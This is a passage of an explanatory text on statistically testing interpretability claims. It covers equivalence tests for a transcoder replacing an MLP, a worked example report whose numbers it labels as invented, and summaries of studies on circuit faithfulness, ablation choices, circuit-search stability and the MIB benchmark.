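The researcher runs two further tests to find the limits of the claim. On Python code, the average KL divergence rises to 0.09, so the claim doesn't extend to code. The second test makes small changes to the MLP's input and compares the resulting changes in the MLP's and transcoder's outputs. These changes have a cosine of 0.85 and a length ratio of 0.9, which gives a normalised MSE of 0.28. That is seven times the normalised MSE of the outputs themselves, which is a reason not to read the transcoder's features as the MLP's own steps.

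### Showing that a difference is small

The researcher still has to decide whether the change in predictions is small enough. Finding no significant difference in an ordinary significance test does not show that the two models perform equally well, though it is commonly mistaken for proof that they do. The test assumes that there is no difference and measures the evidence against that assumption. With few inputs that evidence is usually weak, so a small, noisy experiment can make almost any replacement look equivalent.

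An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference they would treat as negligible. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the researcher claims equivalence only if the data contradict that assumption.

The usual method is called two one-sided tests. Suppose the margin for the average change in loss is 0.02 in either direction, and that across 100 documents the loss rises by 0.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

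1. The standard error of the average is 0.05/√100 = 0.005.
2. The average is 0.015 below the upper margin of 0.02, which is 3 standard errors.
3. It is 0.025 above the lower margin of −0.02, which is 5 standard errors.
4. For 100 documents, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.66 standard errors. Both distances exceed this, so the researcher can claim that the true average change lies within the margin.

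A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The level is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error on its side. In the table, the average and standard deviation stay the same while the number of documents varies.

| Documents | 90% interval for the change in loss | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
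| 10 | −0.024 to 0.034 | No significant difference (p = 0.76) | Inconclusive |
| 100 | −0.003 to 0.013 | No significant difference (p = 0.32) | Equivalent within the margin |
| 10,000 | 0.004 to 0.006 | Significant difference (p < 0.001) | Equivalent within the margin |

With 10 documents, the ordinary test detects no difference, but the true change could still be larger than the margin. With 10,000 documents, there is clearly a difference, but it is smaller than the margin the researcher set for a negligible change.

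The researcher in the example tests the KL divergence, which can't be negative, so only the upper margin matters. With an average of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over 2,000 tokens, the 95% upper limit is 0.014. This limit assumes that the sample hasn't missed rare, enormous values, so the researcher should report the failure rate with it.

#### Choosing the margin

A researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results. One who sees an upper limit of 0.014 and then sets the margin at 0.015 hasn't tested the replacement, because any replacement passes if the margin is wide enough.

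The best justification for a margin is the intended use. Suppose the researcher wants to explain features whose removal changes the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.5 or more. A margin of 0.02 is a twenty-fifth of that, but because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, it allows changes in the logits about a fifth as large as the smallest effects under study. To limit these changes to a tenth, the researcher would need a margin of 0.005.

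Another option is to translate the margin into a familiar quantity, such as training compute. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, as in the earlier example, then a rise in loss from 3.00 to 3.02 is like training with an eighth less compute. Setting the margin as a share of the increase in loss from deleting the component is riskier, for the same reason that loss recovered can mislead.

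Interpretability has no standard margin, so researchers have to justify the one they choose in each report. Some other fields do have a standard. For example, drug regulators generally accept a generic drug if the 90% confidence interval for its absorption, relative to the original's, lies between 80% and 125%.

### The finished report

The table puts the pieces together. All its numbers are invented.

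| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On English web text, the transcoder's output is within 5 of the MLP's on at least 99% of tokens, and substituting it changes the model's predictions by an average KL divergence below 0.02. |
| Vectors compared | Outputs of the layer-6 MLP and its transcoder, before they are added to the residual stream |
| Inputs | 2,000 held-out web documents, one random token from each |
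| Formulas | Cosine averaged over tokens. Normalised MSE is the mean squared error length divided by the mean squared output length, without subtracting the mean. |
| Scores | Cosine 0.98, length ratio 0.98, normalised MSE 0.04, variance explained 0.80 |
| Baselines | Best linear map: cosine 0.96, normalised MSE 0.08. Average output: cosine 0.89, normalised MSE 0.20. |
| Spread of error length | Median 1.6, 99th percentile 4.5, maximum 14 (typical output length: 10) |
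| Failures | 12 of 2,000 errors above 5, so the failure rate is at most 0.97% with 95% confidence |
| Effect on predictions | Transcoder substituted at every position, with no error added back. Average KL 0.012, maximum 1.4. Linear map 0.05, average output 0.20. |
| Equivalence test | Margin of 0.02 fixed in advance. The 95% upper limit is 0.014. |
| Other inputs | Python code: average KL 0.09, outside the margin |
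| Intervention | Small changes to the MLP's input at 500 tokens: responses have cosine 0.85 and normalised MSE 0.28 |
| Second training run | Different random start: cosine 0.98, average KL 0.013 |
| Not tested | Other languages, inputs chosen to cause errors, use alongside transcoders in other layers, whether the steps are the same |

The original sentence is an unqualified claim of equivalence, but the evidence supports equivalence only on one kind of text, within a stated tolerance, and with a known failure on code.

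### Formal tests of six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied formal tests to six published circuits. Two came from small transformers whose weights a compiler had set to carry out a known program, so the correct circuits were known. The other four were the recipient, year and docstring circuits described earlier and an induction circuit, which continues repeated text.

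Their equivalence test scores the circuit and the full model on each input and counts how often the circuit does better. If the two are equivalent, this should happen about half the time, which they defined as between 40% and 60%.

| Circuit | Share of inputs on which the circuit beats the model |
|---|---|
| Induction | 3% |
| Year | 7% |
| Docstring | 10% |
| Recipient | 24% |

All four failed. Shi and colleagues treat the compiled circuits as passing because they perform identically to their models, which left no wins to count.

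The test starts from the assumption that the circuit and the model are equivalent, so, as with an ordinary significance test, passing it doesn't establish that the assumption is true. A circuit that beats the model on only 2 of 10 inputs would pass, with a p-value of 0.18. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their test misses a real difference. The four failures are still sound evidence against equivalence, because the test can reject it. A researcher would need about 70 inputs to show that the true share of inputs on which the circuit beats the model lies between 40% and 60%, even if the circuit won exactly half the time.

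Counting wins also doesn't measure how large each win or loss is. A circuit that beats the model by 10 points on half the inputs and loses by 10 on the rest would pass, while one that always scores 0.001 lower would fail. The results therefore show that the four circuits usually do worse than the model, but not by how much.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with 100 random circuits at each of several sizes. The recipient and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges (the connections between its components). The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the edges. The circuits would seem worthless to a reader who saw only the equivalence test, but might seem nearly perfect to one who saw only the comparison with random circuits.

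In a further test, disabling the whole model strangely did less damage on the recipient and year tasks than disabling the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers replaced the disabled signals with signals from a similar text, but not when they used zeros.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Replacing or deleting a component's signal is called ablation, and researchers can do it in many ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices:

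- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a component's whole output, a single connection or a complete path from input to output
- what to put in place of the original signal, such as zeros, noise, an average or the signal from another text
- whether to ablate every token position or only some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
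- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

The choices can change the result a lot. The original study of the recipient circuit reported that it preserves 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. The researchers had defined the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole attention heads, which left intact many connections that weren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the average rose to nearly 150%. This is a worse match because the circuit's preference for the correct name is now much stronger than the model's.

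A circuit for naming the sport that a famous athlete plays was even more sensitive. The original researchers replaced the signals outside the circuit with averages. When Miller and colleagues instead used signals from prompts about other athletes, accuracy fell to zero. An average signal favours no sport, whereas a signal from a prompt about a basketball player pushes the model towards answering "basketball". Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

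As with normalised MSE, the score also depends on whether researchers divide before or after averaging. Suppose the model's outputs favour the correct name by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's outputs favour it by 3 and 1.5.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average first, then divide | 2.25/2.25 | 100% |
| Divide first, then average | (75% + 300%)/2 | 188% |

The published 87% came from averaging across prompts before calculating the percentage. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with some above 10,000%, so few were close to the average.

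Inconsistent ablations can also make a good circuit-finding method look bad. An earlier study tested three automatic methods for finding circuits in compiled transformers and got fairly weak results. It had defined the correct circuits by ablating with zeros, but the searches used activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues made the definitions and searches consistent, all three methods found the correct circuits perfectly.

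Miller and colleagues conclude that a test should match the claim, so a circuit defined by its connections needs a test that ablates connections. They see no single right answer for other choices. Replacing activations with their averages over prompts for one task preserves whatever those prompts have in common, such as the need for a name, while replacing them with zeros removes it, so the two tests measure different things. For a transcoder, the corresponding choices are whether to substitute it at every token, whether to add its error back, and whether to hold the attention patterns fixed.

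### Repeating the search

A published circuit usually comes from one search on one dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit changes when the search is repeated. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task, the year task, and the task of choosing a verb form that agrees with a noun.

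They varied the data by resampling the original prompts at random with replacement (the bootstrap), by generating new datasets, and by paraphrasing the prompts. They compared two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The third column converts the index to the share of edges that two circuits of equal size would have in common. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

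| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Shared edges, equal-sized circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 72% | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 89% | 15% |

The figures for resampling may exaggerate the problem. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so it contains less information than a new dataset of the same size. The error rates for paraphrasing are not directly comparable with the others either, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task. On that task, the outputs of circuits for one of the Llama models differed from the model's own on about three-quarters of inputs.

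Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small on the recipient task, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the year task, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the same Llama model. The circuits shared only 3 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet their error rates were 20% and 19%, so the error rate alone doesn't show how little the circuits overlap.

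On the recipient and verb tasks, this model's circuits had error rates of 69% or more under every setting. We would expect circuits this poor to disagree, so the year task is better evidence. Méloux and colleagues studied only one family of search methods, and they note that their measure counts every edge equally. A circuit could therefore score as unstable even if its core were stable and only its fringe varied.

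They recommend reporting how much the circuit and its error vary under resampling and across settings. Repeating a search 100 times is practical for fast methods, but training 100 transcoders usually isn't. Even a second training run, as in the invented report, shows whether the scores depend on the random start. The researcher also has to compare the features between the two runs to find out whether they depend on it.

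### What a shared benchmark can settle

Shared tests could make reports shorter and scores easier to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this purpose. One part tests methods that find circuits, and the other tests methods that locate a particular concept, such as the carried digit in an addition, in a model's hidden vectors.

The benchmark fixes many of the details that earlier studies chose for themselves:

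- **Tasks and models.** The circuit tests cover the recipient task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.
- **Ablation.** Each prompt comes with fixed alternative prompts that supply the replacement signals.
- **Test data.** Final scores come from a private test set. For the recipient task, it contains names and objects that are absent from the public data.
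- **Circuit size.** Each method is scored at several sizes, from 0.1% of the model upwards, so researchers can't pick the size that flatters their method.
- **Baseline.** Random circuits show what a method with no information would score.

At each size, the benchmark measures the circuit's faithfulness f, again as a share of the model's preference for the correct answer. Mueller and colleagues turn this into two scores. The performance ratio is the average of f over all sizes, and the model distance is the average gap between f and 1. A circuit with f = 1.5 at every size has a performance ratio of 1.5, which counts as better than a perfect copy's 1.0. Its model distance is 0.5, compared with 0 for the copy.

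Only the model distance is suitable for a fidelity claim. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that one method reached a performance ratio of 3.20 for Gemma on the recipient task. On average, that method's circuits therefore gave the correct name an advantage more than three times as large as the model did.

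A random baseline makes the distances easier to interpret. For GPT-2 small on the recipient task, random circuits had a model distance of 0.75, and several methods achieved 0.03 or less. The choice of ablation also mattered. One search method scored 0.03 when it used signals from the alternative prompts and 0.28 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because the final test also uses the alternative prompts.

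Holding these choices fixed makes scores comparable, but the choices could still be wrong. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no measure of the model's preference is perfect, and that the measure and the alternative prompts partly define the task. Some of the test sets are also small. The private set for simple multiple-choice questions has 50 examples. A circuit that agreed with the model on all 50 of a set of independent inputs could still disagree with it on up to 5.8% of inputs of the same kind, at 95% confidence.

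Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits in the competition. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on which score was used. They did not compare running times, and many combinations of method, model and task had no result.

In the part about concepts, methods that transform the hidden vectors nonlinearly did much better than the standard method on some tasks. For Llama, the average success rate at changing only the country associated with a city rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find a concept that the model doesn't use, because the transformation can learn to compute the concept itself. A trained map between two networks can mislead researchers in the same way.

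Neither part of the benchmark compares a transcoder with its MLP. A researcher making that comparison can use the benchmark's fixed data, private test set and random baseline, but still has to choose and report everything else.

### A shorter report for exploratory work

Much of a full report takes little extra work, even for a researcher who is trying out ideas and will discard most of them. The researcher already knows which vectors they compared, where the inputs came from and which formula they used, and can state each in a sentence. They can compute the median, the maximum and the score of the average output from vectors they already have. A basic substitution test needs one extra run of the model on each text.

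The expensive items are tests on new kinds of data, interventions, searches for failures and repeated training. Exploratory work can leave these out if the wording of the claim is correspondingly weaker. A minimal report on an early version of the invented transcoder could be:

"On 200 tokens from 200 held-out web documents, the transcoder's outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with those of the layer-6 MLP, measured before the residual addition. Using the MLP's average output in place of the transcoder's outputs gave 0.89. The normalised MSE, calculated without subtracting the mean, was 0.04. The largest error had length 9, compared with a typical output length of 10. We have not tested how replacing the MLP with the transcoder affects the model's predictions, how closely their outputs match on other kinds of text, or whether the transcoder uses the same steps as the MLP."

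This supports the claim that the transcoder approximates the MLP's output on a sample of web text. It doesn't show that the two are equivalent or that the MLP computes its output using the transcoder's features. If the researcher later uses those features to explain the model's prediction on a particular prompt, they need at least a substitution test and an intervention on that prompt.
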